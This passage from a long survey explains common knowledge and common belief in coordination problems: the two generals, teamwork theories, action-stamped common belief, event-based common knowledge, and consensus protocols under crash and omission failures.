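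These defaults depend on the stakes. In one of Thomason's examples, someone emails an accountant and assumes that the message has arrived. The sender then realises that a lost message could lead to a large fine, drops the assumption and asks for an acknowledgement. Defaults make common belief easier to acquire in everyday life, but they don't help the generals much, because a default belief can be false and a general who risks losing a division has good reason to question it.

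The best reply to Lederman is that the original impossibility result doesn't assume anyone is rational. The proof that removes the last message requires only that the protocol be deterministic and that the generals attack together or not at all in every run. Lederman accepts in a note that this requirement may be well motivated for protocols, though not for generals deciding what is rational to do.

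The generals in Lederman's example don't meet this requirement. Suppose each will attack after sending two messages. If the first two messages arrive but the third is lost, North has sent two and South only one, so North attacks alone. When the enemy is weak, each message has a 0.9 chance of arriving, so this happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The generals can't avoid this risk, but it can be rational for them to take it if they lack common knowledge of rationality.

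## Rescuers and a robot who act at different times

The two generals needed common knowledge because they had to attack at the same moment. In many joint tasks the agents act at different times, but theories of teamwork have usually still required common belief. Common belief is defined like common knowledge, but with belief in place of knowledge, so it can be false.

*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) compares ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in ordinary traffic follow the same signs and rules, but they aren't a team. A convoy seems to act more like a single agent with beliefs and goals of its own. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) had already argued that a team must be aware of, and care about, how the group effort as a whole is going. According to *A Reading of Philip R. Cohen and Hector J. Levesque's Teamwork* (Hoffman, 2003), Cohen and Levesque stress that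 agents who jointly intend something need mutual knowledge of their intentions and commitments. Teamwork researchers often write "mutual" where logicians write "common".

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, find the same requirement in work by Grosz and Kraus and by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In Bratman's theory, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends this to happen through the other's intention and compatible plans, and all of this is common knowledge. Roy and Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Shared intentions, loose groups, and pooled knowledge*, point out that Bratman's 2014 version presents these conditions only as sufficient, so it doesn't rule out sharing an intention without common knowledge.

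The argument for requiring mutual belief is that each member will do their part only if they believe that the others will do theirs. The others are in the same position, so each member must also believe that the others believe this, and so on. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built this idea into STEAM, a program for teams of software agents whose members may send messages to reach mutual belief.

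### A rescue without common belief

Friedenberg and Halpern show the flaw in the argument with an imaginary rescue. An earthquake has brought down a large building with people inside. Rescuers can enter safely, but trying to leave could disturb the structure. The commander could wait a week for a heavy machine that can lift the roof by itself, or send rescuers in to shore up parts of the roof so that a more readily available robot can remove it piece by piece. Shoring up the roof makes it even more dangerous to leave before the robot has removed it.

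The commander chooses the second plan, explains it to the rescuers and tells them to expect the robot in two or three hours. They go in and secure the roof. But many other buildings need the robot, and it takes almost eight hours to arrive. The commander then enters the plan into the robot's system and adds that the rescuers have done their part.

The rescuers and the robot never have common belief in the plan. Before the robot arrives, it has no beliefs about the plan. After it arrives, it must allow that the rescuers may have given up on the plan. If its software required common belief, it would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for the heavy machine. Yet nothing prevents the robot from finishing the job. When the rescuers did their work, they expected the robot to come, and the robot knows this when it starts.

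The argument for common belief does not account for when the agents hold their beliefs. When the rescuers go in, they must believe that the robot will do its part when it arrives. They must also believe that the robot will then believe that they did theirs, and so on. This chain of beliefs can be endless even if the agents never hold them all at the same time. If everyone had to act at once, the team would need ordinary common belief.

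The rescue also differs from the bank example, in which the head office reactivated an account before another agent cashed a cheque. The head office didn't need to know anything about the cheque, so the nested knowledge ended with the first agent. The rescuers act first too, but their work is useless and dangerous unless the robot follows, so they and the robot each need beliefs about what the other does.

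### Time-stamped and action-stamped common belief

Friedenberg and Halpern define belief using the runs and points of the earlier model. At each point an agent considers certain points possible, and it believes whatever holds at all of them. The actual point need not be among them, so the agent can be wrong.

Their first definition gives each agent a time at which its beliefs count. Let t(i, r) be that time for agent i in run r. Then:

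- Eᵗψ holds in run r if every agent i in the group believes ψ at the point (r, t(i, r)).
- Cᵗψ, "ψ is time-stamped common belief", holds if Eᵗψ, EᵗEᵗψ, EᵗEᵗEᵗψ and so on all hold.

Halpern and Moses used a similar idea in 1990, but they considered what each agent knew when its own clock showed the same fixed time. Here the times can differ between agents and depend on events.

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the definition with two generals, Y and Z. General Y is on a hill above an enemy she is too weak to defeat, and she must move on before General Z arrives at noon the next day. As her training recommends, she sets traps to delay the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning she receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

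Before noon Z doesn't know that the enemy is there, and from 11:30 Y believes that Z will never come, so they never have common belief. But they do have time-stamped common belief if we take Y's beliefs when she sets the traps and Z's when he arrives. This requires time-stamped common belief that both will follow their training. The training isn't essential, because if Y had invented the plan on the spot, a reliable messenger could have given Z the same beliefs.

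In a second version, Y sets traps south of a town and then more to the west. She acts at two times, but t(Y, r) can only be one of them. If we choose the time of the southern traps, the definition places no condition on what she believed while setting the western ones. By then, she could have lost all hope that Z would arrive.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore introduce a variable, ACTINGᵢ, which is true whenever agent i is doing something towards the group's plan. It can be true many times in a run, or never.

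- Eᵃψ holds in run r if every agent i in the group believes ψ at every point of r where ACTINGᵢ is true.
- Cᵃψ, "ψ is action-stamped common belief", holds if Eᵃψ, EᵃEᵃψ, EᵃEᵃEᵃψ and so on all hold.

Time-stamped common belief is the special case in which each agent acts exactly once in every run, at time t(i, r).

The rescuers' beliefs matter only while they are working on the roof, so losing hope afterwards doesn't affect the plan. But if they lost hope halfway through and carried on anyway, the team would no longer have action-stamped common belief that everyone will do their part.

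The definition resembles how game theorists describe turn-taking games, where they usually specify a player's information only at the points where that player moves. Friedenberg and Halpern were surprised to find no earlier study of this form of common belief.

### When the condition is necessary and sufficient

They also prove that action-stamped common belief is, "in a sense", exactly what joint behaviour requires. To state the result, they add a variable for when each agent should act according to the group's plan. Let χ be the fact that, throughout the run, every member acts whenever they should. A group has the joint-behaviour property in a system if, at every point of every run,

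ACTINGᵢ → Bᵢχ

where Bᵢ means "agent i believes". In other words, nobody acts towards the plan without believing that everyone will do their part.

The first theorem is that if a group has this property, then χ is action-stamped common belief at every point. The second theorem is the converse.

The proof of the first theorem follows lines between points, as the proof for the two generals did, but it uses only the beliefs of agents who are acting. Each step goes from a point to any moment in the same run when a member is acting, and then to a point that this member considers possible at that moment. A fact is action-stamped common belief exactly when it holds at every point we can reach in one or more steps.

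The last step to any reachable point starts at a moment when some member is acting. By the joint-behaviour property, that member believes χ at that moment, so χ holds at every point the member considers possible, including the one reached. Therefore χ holds at every reachable point, which makes it action-stamped common belief.

The converse follows immediately, because the first level of action-stamped common belief is that everyone who acts believes χ when they act, which is the joint-behaviour property.

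Both proofs still work if we replace χ with any other fact. For example, if agents never act without believing that the roof is secure, then it is action-stamped common belief that the roof is secure. If the designers ensure that every member has the right belief whenever it acts, in every possible run, the beliefs about beliefs follow, and the robot doesn't need to check an endless list of them.

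This also means that the theorems can't show whether joint behaviour requires a belief in χ. Friedenberg and Halpern argue that it does, using an example in which two incompetent crooks, Jasper and Horace, independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows about only half of the security systems. By luck, each disables the half that the other has missed, so both escape with a small fortune, and neither learns of the other. Friedenberg and Halpern think this isn't joint behaviour, because neither crook expected any help.

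Most people would probably agree that the joint-behaviour property should exclude the crooks, but it also excludes less obvious cases. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig describes two survivors of a nuclear strike who launch a retaliatory strike that requires both of them. They can't communicate, and each thinks it highly unlikely that the other is alive. Ludwig holds that they can still share an intention. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that he has a broader kind of cooperation in mind, and they agree that this kind doesn't require agents to be sure of one another.

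People also have good reasons to join in when they expect their partner to drop out. *Lucky joint action* (Schönherr 2018) gives an example in which someone offers you a million dollars to complete a five-mile run with Bob, who will give up at the first sign of rain. Rain looks likely, but the prize makes it worth trying. If you and Bob do finish, it seems odd to say that your doubts at the start mean you didn't run together. So the equivalence is best read as a result about tasks in which nobody should act without being sure of the others. The rescue is one of these, because the rescuers are risking their lives.

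The plan can fail even when the joint-behaviour property holds. If the robot broke down on its way, the rescuers would still have acted on the belief that it would come. Action-stamped common belief is sufficient for the property, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone's belief is true.

### Groups whose members change

The first firefighters at a burning building start work before they know who else will come, and some may leave before the last ones arrive. To cover such cases, Friedenberg and Halpern replace the fixed group with a function S that gives the set of members at each point. An agent's beliefs count only at points where the agent is a member and is acting.

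Suppose one firefighter clears the ground floor and leaves, and another arrives later to clear the floor above. The first needs to believe that whoever is there later will clear the upper floor, but doesn't need to know who. The second needs to believe that the earlier members did their part. The theorems also hold for groups like this, whose members act at different times.

### Common knowledge between events

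Friedenberg and Halpern asked what teamwork requires. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, independently arrived at a definition related to theirs by asking why common knowledge is so hard to obtain. Agents must all gain common knowledge at the same instant, which the robots R2 and D2 couldn't do because they were unsure how long a message took.

Gonczarowski and Moses prove that two agents without a shared clock can reply to each other's messages forever, and even learn the exact round-trip time, without gaining any new common knowledge. This holds as long as they can't tell how much of that time each direction takes. Online meetings have the same problem, so new ideas raised there never become common knowledge in the strict sense.

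The new definition ties each agent's knowledge to a local event, which is an event that the agent always knows is happening when it happens. If Alice sends Bob a message, sending it is a local event for her, and receiving it is a local event for him. For an agent i with local event e, define

Kᵢ@e φ: e occurs at some time in the run, and i knows φ whenever e occurs.

A fact φ is common knowledge between Alice as she sends the message and Bob as he receives it if each knows φ when their own event occurs, each also knows then that both know φ at their respective events, and so on without end. If the agents' knowledge doesn't change over time, this is the same as the traditional definition.

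As with action-stamped belief, we don't need to check every level. Gonczarowski and Moses prove an induction rule that applies here. Suppose that whenever a fact is true of a run, every agent's event occurs in that run and each agent knows the fact when its own event occurs. Then, whenever the fact is true, it is common knowledge between those events. Let the fact be that Alice sends the message at some time in the run. Alice knows this when she sends it. If delivery is certain, Bob will receive the message and will then know the fact too. The fact is therefore common knowledge between the sending and the receipt, however long the message takes.

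Planning software can use a similar shortcut for ordinary common belief. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) describes a method that repeatedly calculates the agents' perspectives on one another until the result stops changing, which takes three rounds in one example.

The one condition on the events is that in every run, either all of them occur or none does. Gonczarowski and Moses call this co-occurrence. The events can occur far apart in time. A note sent by carrier pigeon can become common knowledge in this sense even though it takes seven or eight hours to arrive, provided that pigeons never get lost.

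### An emissary who takes one or two hours

Gonczarowski and Moses apply the definition to two generals in separate camps who want to attack a city together at sundown if conditions are right. Each must start preparing at least an hour beforehand, but wants to avoid preparing for an attack that doesn't happen. Around noon, the first general learns whether conditions will be right. She sends the second general an emissary, who is certain to arrive but may take between one and two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, although both can recognise noon and sundown.

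If the generals waited for common knowledge in the traditional sense, they would still be waiting at sundown, too late to prepare. But the good conditions are common knowledge between the first general when she sends the emissary and the second when the emissary arrives. If each prepares then, both are ready in time, and neither would do better by acting differently.

Gonczarowski and Moses concede that nobody needs a theory of knowledge to find this solution. The theory becomes more useful when the right plan is harder to see. They study games of 100 periods, numbered 0 to 99, in which the first general must commit to an attack by period 49 and the second by period 99. The second general can learn about the conditions only from the first. The best plan depends on how messages travel:

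| How messages travel | The first general commits if | The second general commits if |
|---|---|---|
| The first general's messages take 50 or 51 periods | Conditions are good | She hears that they are good |
| The first general's messages take 1 to 100 periods, and replies take 2 or 3 | She gets a reply confirming that the good news arrived in time | She hears the good news by period 46 on her own clock |
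| The second general may never turn up, and only messages sent on a general's arrival are fast | Conditions are good and the second general reports that she is there | She hears that they are good |

In the first row, the first general has to commit before the second can have heard anything, much as the rescuers had to act before the robot knew about them.

One rule covers all three cases. The generals tell each other everything they know. Each then commits as soon as there are two events, one for each general, such that it is common knowledge between those events that conditions are good and that both events happen before the deadlines. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that if a failed attack is an infinite loss, no plan that avoids failed attacks does better than this rule. If the loss is finite, a similar rule uses common p-belief tied to events.

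The new definition also preserves Aumann's result that two people who start from the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that their current probabilities differ, but only for facts that don't change over time. If Alice sends Bob a letter on a rainy Monday and he reads it on a sunny Tuesday, she is certain when she sends it that it is raining today, and he is certain when he reads it that it isn't. Alice when she sends the letter and Bob when he reads it can have common knowledge that they are certain of these different things. They would have to agree, however, about whether it rained on Monday.

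### When messages can get lost

Neither definition solves the problem of unreliable messengers. In the electronic mail game, North can't be sure that South will ever receive the first message. Sending and receipt don't co-occur, so the enemy's weakness isn't common knowledge between them.

Action-stamped common belief is easier to obtain here because it places no condition on agents who never act. If North attacks when it sends the message and South attacks when it receives it, each knows, when it attacks, that the enemy is weak. The enemy's weakness is then action-stamped common belief, even in runs where the message is lost and North attacks alone.

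The generals may also meet Friedenberg and Halpern's condition for joint behaviour, depending on how we define South's part. If South's part is to attack whenever the enemy is weak, North can't be sure that South will do it, and the condition fails. If South's part is to attack only after receiving a message, South does its part by staying in camp when none arrives. The condition then holds even though North may attack alone. A designer who uses the condition must therefore define each agent's part so that the task succeeds whenever everyone does theirs.

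### Whether partners must know each other's goals

All these conditions concern facts and actions, and they leave open whether the agents must also know what their partners are trying to achieve. Bratman allows partners to have different reasons for acting. One person may help paint a house because they dislike its colour, and another because they want to get rid of mildew. But his conditions for sharing an intention include common knowledge that each of them intends that they paint it.

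In *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, Blomberg (2016) argues that philosophers have mostly taken this requirement for granted, and that without it people can still be jointly responsible for an action and treat each other as partners instead of tools.

Blomberg's counterexample, which Schönherr discusses, involves Hector and Celia, who are building a tower of blocks. Each intends that they build it together. But Hector wrongly believes that Celia thinks he only wants to cover the top of each of her blocks, so their intentions aren't common knowledge. This doesn't affect the tower, because Hector would cover the top of her blocks in either case. He has no reason to expect Celia to stop, so he has no reason to stop either.

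Some mistakes about intentions do matter, because they lead to a wrong prediction about what the partner will do. In a similar case from Schönherr, two people intend to build a house of cards, but one wrongly thinks that the other expects a game of blackjack. The mistaken person will expect the other to give up on the house of cards, and so has no reason to start.

This fits Friedenberg and Halpern's response to Blomberg. They find the counterexample compelling, but say it doesn't affect their theorems, which require beliefs only about whether others will do their parts. Blomberg's case shows that we shouldn't replace χ with a statement about shared intentions. Likewise, the robot needs to know that the rescuers have secured the roof, but not whether they did it to save lives or to earn overtime.

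Knowing a partner's goal can even prevent cooperation. Schönherr imagines two people travelling together from Baltimore to Philadelphia. One wants them to go on to New York, the other to Ocean City, and each wrongly assumes that they agree. They discover the mistake only in Philadelphia. If either had known the other's goal beforehand, that person would have flown to their own destination instead.

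Schönherr argues that the two travellers still went to Philadelphia together, even though one thought they were going on to New York and the other thought they were going on to Ocean City. One objection, based on work by Ben Laurence and Hans Bernhard Schmid, is that partners in a joint action must be able to give the same correct explanation of what they are doing. These travellers would give different explanations, and both would be wrong. It would be more natural to say that whether the travellers knew enough about each other to act together depends on the task. Each correctly expected the other to travel as far as Philadelphia, so they knew enough for that trip, but not for a trip to either of the later destinations.

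Goals become more important when circumstances change. In another of Schönherr's examples, Sarah goes running with Bob only because she believes he would carry on if it rained. She is wrong, but the weather stays dry and they finish the run. Her decision depended on what Bob would do in a situation that never arose. If she had known his protocol, she could have predicted this without knowing his goals. People rarely know one another's protocols in such detail, so they often have to predict what a partner will do from what the partner wants.

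### One member who knows everyone's part

Sometimes only one member needs to know what the others intend. Roy and Schwenkenbecher study "loose groups", such as protest movements, which have no formal structure and no reliable or fully open way to communicate. Their members usually can't obtain common knowledge, but some of these groups still plan and coordinate.

In their main example, two painters work on a house under a forewoman, Claire. She has spoken to each separately. Each knows that they belong to a team, that Claire has told the other the same, and that she will coordinate the work. The painters can't communicate directly or check what she says. She collects their progress reports and gives them instructions, and the house gets painted. The painters' intentions aren't common knowledge, but Claire knows them all.

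Roy and Schwenkenbecher call this pooled knowledge. A fact is pooled knowledge in a group if at least one member knows it, and if it would still be distributed knowledge if no member knew it. The second condition ensures that the information is spread across the group. Suppose Ann sees one coin, Ben sees another, and a third person sees both. If both coins show heads, that fact is pooled knowledge, because Ann's and Ben's information together would still imply it if the third person looked away. But if only the third person can see a coin, which side it shows is distributed knowledge but not pooled knowledge.

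They then replace common knowledge with pooled knowledge in Bratman's conditions, and add that whoever has the full picture must be aware of having it. This person also intends the joint activity and can see that it may depend on someone coordinating it. If rational, this person will therefore take on the role of coordinator and make that clear enough to the others. The others then have grounds to think the plan can work, even if they don't know who all the members are.

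The conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. They don't cover a case where many people separately cut their carbon emissions in the hope of meeting a shared target, though each thinks it unlikely that enough others will. These people may share an intention in some minimal sense, but they can't revise the plan together or divide up the work. A team of coordinators would allow them to do both.

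Friedenberg and Halpern suggest studying when pooled knowledge leads to action-stamped common belief. In the painting example, it leads to such belief if, in every possible run, anyone who works on the house believes that everyone will do their part. But Roy and Schwenkenbecher require only that group members consider it possible that the plan will succeed. A painter who trusts Claire but doubts that the other painter will finish can therefore share the intention to paint the house without meeting the condition for joint behaviour.

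## Agreeing on a value when members may crash

The rescuers' plan would have failed if the robot had broken down on its way, because nobody else could do its part. Many computer systems have to finish their task even if some members fail. The standard example is consensus, in which several processes (programs running on separate computers) must agree on one value even though some of them may crash. For instance, copies of a database use consensus to agree on the order in which to carry out requests.

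In binary consensus, each process starts with 0 or 1. All processes that never crash must eventually decide on the same value, and some process must have started with that value. They needn't decide at the same time.

In *Unbeatable Consensus*, Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014) study this task in a network that works in rounds. In each round, every process sends messages to all the others, and the messages arrive by the end of the round. A process that crashes during a round may reach only some of the others, and sends nothing afterwards. At most t of the n processes can crash, and f is the number that do.

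The rounds are essential because they let a process treat a missing message as proof that the sender has crashed. In an asynchronous network, the message may only be late, and *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026) notes that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in such a network if even one process may crash.

In the earlier cases, agents needed to know what had happened, what others were doing or what others knew. In consensus, a process may also need to know that the others do not know something.

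### Knowing that nobody knows of a 0

Castañeda and colleagues begin with two necessary conditions for deciding a value. Some process must have started with that value, and no process that is still running may have decided the other value or be deciding it now. If the second condition failed, two processes could decide different values and both survive. By the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem, a process must know that both conditions hold when it decides.

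The second condition creates a circularity like the one at the junction, because whether a process may decide 1 depends on when others decide 0, and the reverse. Castañeda and colleagues remove it by giving priority to 0, in two steps:

1. A process decides 0 as soon as it knows that some process started with 0. No correct protocol can decide 0 any earlier.
2. Under this rule, a running process has decided 0 exactly when it knows of a 0. A process can therefore decide 1 as soon as it knows that no running process knows of a 0.

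The two rules can't lead surviving processes to different values. If no running process knows of a 0, none can learn of one later, because crashed processes send no messages.

Consider three processes, P, Q and R, of which up to two may crash. P starts with 0, and Q and R start with 1. P crashes in the first round after telling only Q about its 0. At the end of that round, Q decides 0. R has heard from Q but not from P, so it knows that P has crashed. R doesn't know of any 0, but it can't decide 1, because P may have started with 0 and told Q. In the second round, Q tells R about P's 0, and R decides 0.

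Suppose that P crashes before telling anyone. R has the same local state after the first round as in the previous case, so it must wait again, although this time no running process knows of a 0. Q must wait for the same reason. In the second round, each learns that the other heard nothing from P, so both decide 1 without ever finding out that P started with 0.

In a larger network, a 0 could pass from one crashing process to another for several rounds. A process can rule this out if there is a past moment at which it can account for every process, either because it has received what that process knew then, directly or through others, or because it knows that process had already crashed. If no process running at that moment knew of a 0, none running now can know of one.

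If there is no such moment, at least one process has been unaccounted for at every time so far. Castañeda and colleagues call this sequence of processes a hidden path, because a 0 could have travelled along it unnoticed. Each extra round of doubt requires another crash, so f crashes can prolong the doubt for at most f rounds, and everyone decides by the end of round f + 1.

### Protocols that cannot be beaten

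The first consensus protocols always ran for t + 1 rounds. This is long enough because a 0 that takes t + 1 rounds to reach a process must have passed through t + 1 others. At least one of those never crashes, so it will have sent the 0 to every process. So after t + 1 rounds, either every running process knows of a 0 or none does.

Later protocols stop early, typically by having a process decide once it has received messages from the same set of processes in two consecutive rounds. These protocols can also finish by round f + 1, but Castañeda and colleagues describe a case in which their protocol takes 3 rounds and a leading early-stopping protocol takes t + 1.

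In this case, t = 10 and twelve processes all start with 1. Process 1 crashes in round 1 without sending anything. In round 2, process 2 crashes after reaching only process 12, and process 3 crashes after reaching everyone except process 12. No process crashes in round 3, and one more crashes silently in each of rounds 4 to 10. Every survivor loses contact with one more process in each of the first ten rounds, so the early-stopping protocol continues until round 11.

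But by the end of round 3, each survivor has heard from process 12, which heard from process 2, and from others that heard from process 3. It can therefore account for every process at the end of round 1. No process running then knew of a 0, so the survivor decides 1.

Castañeda and colleagues prove that their protocol is unbeatable, their term for optimal in the sense used for the junction. Any correct protocol that makes one decision earlier than theirs must make another later, either with the same starting values and crashes or with different ones.

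To see why, suppose that a rival protocol never decides later than the original protocol. A process that starts with 0 must then decide before any messages arrive, and it can only choose 0, because it doesn't know of any 1. A process that hears of this 0 must also have decided by then. It can't have chosen 1, because the sender has decided 0 and may survive. Repeating this argument shows that every process in the rival protocol decides 0 exactly when it first knows of a 0. A process can therefore decide 1 only when it knows that no running process knows of a 0, which is no earlier than in the original protocol.

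An unbeatable protocol is not necessarily the fastest in every case. If we swap the roles of 0 and 1, we get another unbeatable protocol, in which processes that start with 1 decide immediately. No protocol can be as fast as both, because processes with different starting values would immediately decide on different values.

In both protocols, a single process's starting value can determine the outcome. Castañeda and colleagues also give an unbeatable protocol that favours the majority. A process decides once it knows which value the majority started with. If it can rule out a hidden path before then, it chooses the more common of the values it has seen.

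In 2001, Halpern, Moses and Orli Waarts published the early-stopping protocol that takes t + 1 rounds in the case above, and mistakenly argued that it was unbeatable. Castañeda and colleagues traced the mistake to a step in the proof that nobody had written out in full. *Unbeatable Set Consensus via Topological and Combinatorial Reasoning* (2016) extends the idea of hidden paths to a task in which processes may settle on a limited number of different values.

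### When a crashed member's decision still counts

Ordinary consensus does not require the surviving processes to agree with what a process decided before it crashed. Suppose Q crashes at the start of the second round, after deciding 0 but before telling R. R then hears from nobody, knows that it is the only process left and decides 1. This disagreement would be a serious problem if Q had already told a customer that a payment had gone through.

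Uniform consensus requires every process that decides to choose the same value, even if it crashes soon afterwards. To decide 0, a process must know that some process that never crashes knows of a 0. Suppose P knows of a 0 and tells Q in the first round. If only one process can crash, Q can decide 0 after that round, because P and Q both know of the 0 and at least one of them will survive. If two can crash, Q must wait until the end of the second round, when it has told R, so that at least one of the three will survive.

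Castañeda and colleagues' unbeatable protocol lets members agree on a value by round f + 2, where f is the number of members that actually crash. In some cases it finishes in one round, while the fastest earlier protocol takes t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of crashes the protocol must tolerate.

### Deciding in the same round

Some tasks require the surviving processes to decide at the same time. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) gives the examples of releasing stock market information fairly and coordinating the actuators that control an aircraft. The processes then need common knowledge that some process started with the value they choose. They can get common knowledge, which the two generals also needed but could not get, because at most t processes can crash and every message from a working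 process arrives on time.

In 1990, Cynthia Dwork and Yoram Moses worked out the earliest possible decision time. Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues restate this result in *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025). The result depends on clean rounds, in which all the running processes receive the same messages. If the processes share everything they know in a clean round, they all know of the same starting values afterwards, but they can't decide until it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred.

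Crashes delay this the most if they happen one at a time, since each can spoil a different round. If several processes crash early, some of those crashes are wasted. Suppose that after k rounds the running processes' pooled information shows that d processes have crashed. The waste W is the largest value that d − k reaches during the run, and the earliest time for a joint decision is after

min(t + 1, n − 1) − W

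rounds. The table compares this with ordinary consensus for 20 processes that all start with 1, when up to 10 may crash.

| Crashes | Rounds for ordinary consensus | Rounds to decide together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 |
| 5 processes, silent from the start | 2 | 7 |
| 10 processes, silent from the start | 2 | 2 |
| One more process falls silent in each of rounds 1 to 10 | 11 | 11 |

If nobody crashes, every process knows all the starting values after one round. But each process must allow that another may have missed a message, or may suspect that someone else did, and so on, so deciding together takes ten more rounds. If ten processes, the most that can crash, are silent from the start, the others can decide together after two rounds, because by then it is common knowledge among them that no more crashes are possible.

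### What processes lose by sending less

Designers of the fastest protocols usually assume that every process sends everything it knows in every round. Van der Meyden points out that the processes' local states can then grow exponentially, and that for some kinds of failure the calculations become intractable. Ordinary consensus with crashes avoids this problem. In Castañeda and colleagues' protocol, the number of bits one process needs to send another over the whole run grows only in proportion to f log n.

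Joint decisions can take longer when processes send less information. In FloodSet, a simple protocol, each process sends only the set of starting values it has seen, so the processes learn nothing from one another about crashes. They need 11 rounds in every row of the table. Alpturer and colleagues' protocol, SendWaste, adds one number to each message, an estimate of the waste. Each process counts the messages missing in a round, subtracts the round number, and passes on the highest estimate it has made or received.

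This is enough to decide at most one round later than the best possible protocol. Suppose five processes crash in the first round, and each fails to reach only one survivor, a different one for each crashed process. The survivors' pooled information reveals all five crashes after one round, so the waste is 4 and the best protocol decides after 7 rounds. With SendWaste, no survivor has counted more than one missing message after the first round. In the second round every survivor misses messages from all five, so they estimate the waste as 5 − 2 = 3 and decide after 8 rounds.

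Protocols can also fail to use the information they do exchange. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* reports that a model checker found this failure in FloodSet. With three processes and up to two crashes, the published version waits for three rounds, but the processes already have the common knowledge they need after two.

### When messages go missing but senders keep running

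A faulty process may also fail to send some of its messages but keep running. Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023), in *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, show that processes can then no longer decide 0 whenever they hear of a 0. Suppose one process is silent and all the others start with 1. The others must eventually decide 1, because the silent process may have started with 1 too. But if it started with 0 and tells one of them just before they decide, that process would decide 0 and the rest would decide 1. This can't happen with crashes, because a crashed process stays silent.

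The solution is for processes to ignore old reports of a 0. A process decides 0 only if it started with 0 or knows that another process has just decided 0. The 0 must therefore pass along a chain of processes, each deciding one round after the previous one. A process decides 1 once it knows that no process is currently deciding 0.

Alpturer and colleagues compare three ways of exchanging information under this kind of rule. The round counts below are for 20 processes, up to 10 of which may be faulty. The first two columns of counts assume that no messages are lost.

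| What each process sends | Total bits grow with | Someone starts with 0 | All start with 1 | All start with 1, 10 silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its decision | n² | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Its decision, and until then whether it started with 1 | n²t | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Everything it knows | n⁴t² | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column shows what the shorter messages leave out. With full information, after two rounds the ten working processes have common knowledge of which ten processes are faulty. They then know that all the other processes are reliable and that no reliable process has decided 0, so they can decide 1.

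With the medium-length messages, a process can only count how many others report that they started with 1 and are undecided. After m rounds, a chain of decisions on 0 would have involved m processes, leaving at most 20 − m to send such reports. The ten reports therefore rule out a chain only when m reaches 11.

If failures are rare, full information may not be worth the extra communication, since it brings no gain when every message arrives. Even the shortest messages delay a failure-free run only if every process starts with 1, which happens once in 2ⁿ runs if all combinations of starting values are equally likely. Goren and Moses found a similar trade-off between messages and rounds in atomic commitment, where the sites of a database must all commit a transaction or all abort it.

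When processes send less, the behavior of faulty ones also matters. In van der Meyden's example of simultaneous agreement, the usual rule is that a process decides as soon as it discovers that it is faulty. If it instead carries on as though nothing were wrong, the working processes receive more information and can sometimes decide earlier.

### Evidence that survives a crash

Real networks don't run in perfect rounds, but designers can come close inside a data centre. *Scalable datacenter replication with mostly-synchronous consensus on hardware* (2026) describes a protocol that discards late messages, treats them as omissions and finishes within f + 2 or t + 1 rounds, whichever is smaller. Over longer distances, protocols typically ensure that processes never disagree, however slow the network is, but guarantee a decision only when message delays are bounded.

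Burgelin, Murat and colleagues (2026) design such protocols in *KCensus* by specifying what a process must know before it decides. Each process accepts the first value it receives. A process may commit to a value it proposed once it knows that enough others have accepted the value and that enough of them have a record of one another's acceptances.

Processes must keep records so that the evidence for a decision survives crashes. Suppose that up to three of seven processes may crash, and that two proposers rely on groups that share only one member. That member accepts only one value, so the proposers can't both commit. But if that member and both proposers crash, the survivors may be unable to tell which value was chosen. If a fourth process must record the shared member's choice before a proposer commits, at least one of the four will survive.

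Existing protocols meet this requirement in different ways. With seven processes, Fast Paxos needs six to accept a value. EPaxos needs only five, because proposers and the processes that accept their values also record one another's acceptances. Burgelin and colleagues' software instead searches for the set of knowledge requirements that gives the shortest delays in a particular network. In tests on a database spread across Amazon's cloud regions, this reduced the average delay by up to 16% compared with competing protocols.

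## Choosing matching parts of a plan without talking

In consensus, every process runs a protocol that the designers chose in advance, so each can rely on the others to follow it. Agents who make their own plans don't have this advantage. Suppose Ann and Ben will succeed if both go left or both go right, but they must choose at the same moment, without communicating. Each understands the task, wants to succeed and knows that the same is true of the other. Both know two plans that would work, but neither knows which side to choose. If each decides by tossing a coin, they will fail half the time.

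Like the two generals, the agents would need common knowledge of what both are doing. A designer could provide this by programming both to go left, but here nobody has decided which protocol either agent follows.

### Four claims about what a group can do

*Together We Know How to Achieve* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) begins with a traveller at a fork. One road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but she doesn't know which is which. She knows she has a strategy for reaching prosperity, because one of the roads goes there. But she doesn't know how to get there, because knowing how requires a single choice that works in every situation she can't tell apart from the actual one.

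We can therefore make four different claims about a group and its goal. In the table, each column adds one claim that holds.

| Claim | Fork where both roads may be deadly | Fork with one safe road | Left or right | Left or right, with a shared rule to keep left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A winning plan exists | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The group knows that one exists | no | yes | yes | yes |
| There is one plan the group knows to work | no | no | yes | yes |
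| Each member knows its own part | no | no | no | yes |

In the first column, one road is safe, but the traveller doesn't know this. A lone traveller who knows a plan that works also knows her part in it, so the third claim can be true without the fourth only for groups.

### Strategies that an agent can follow

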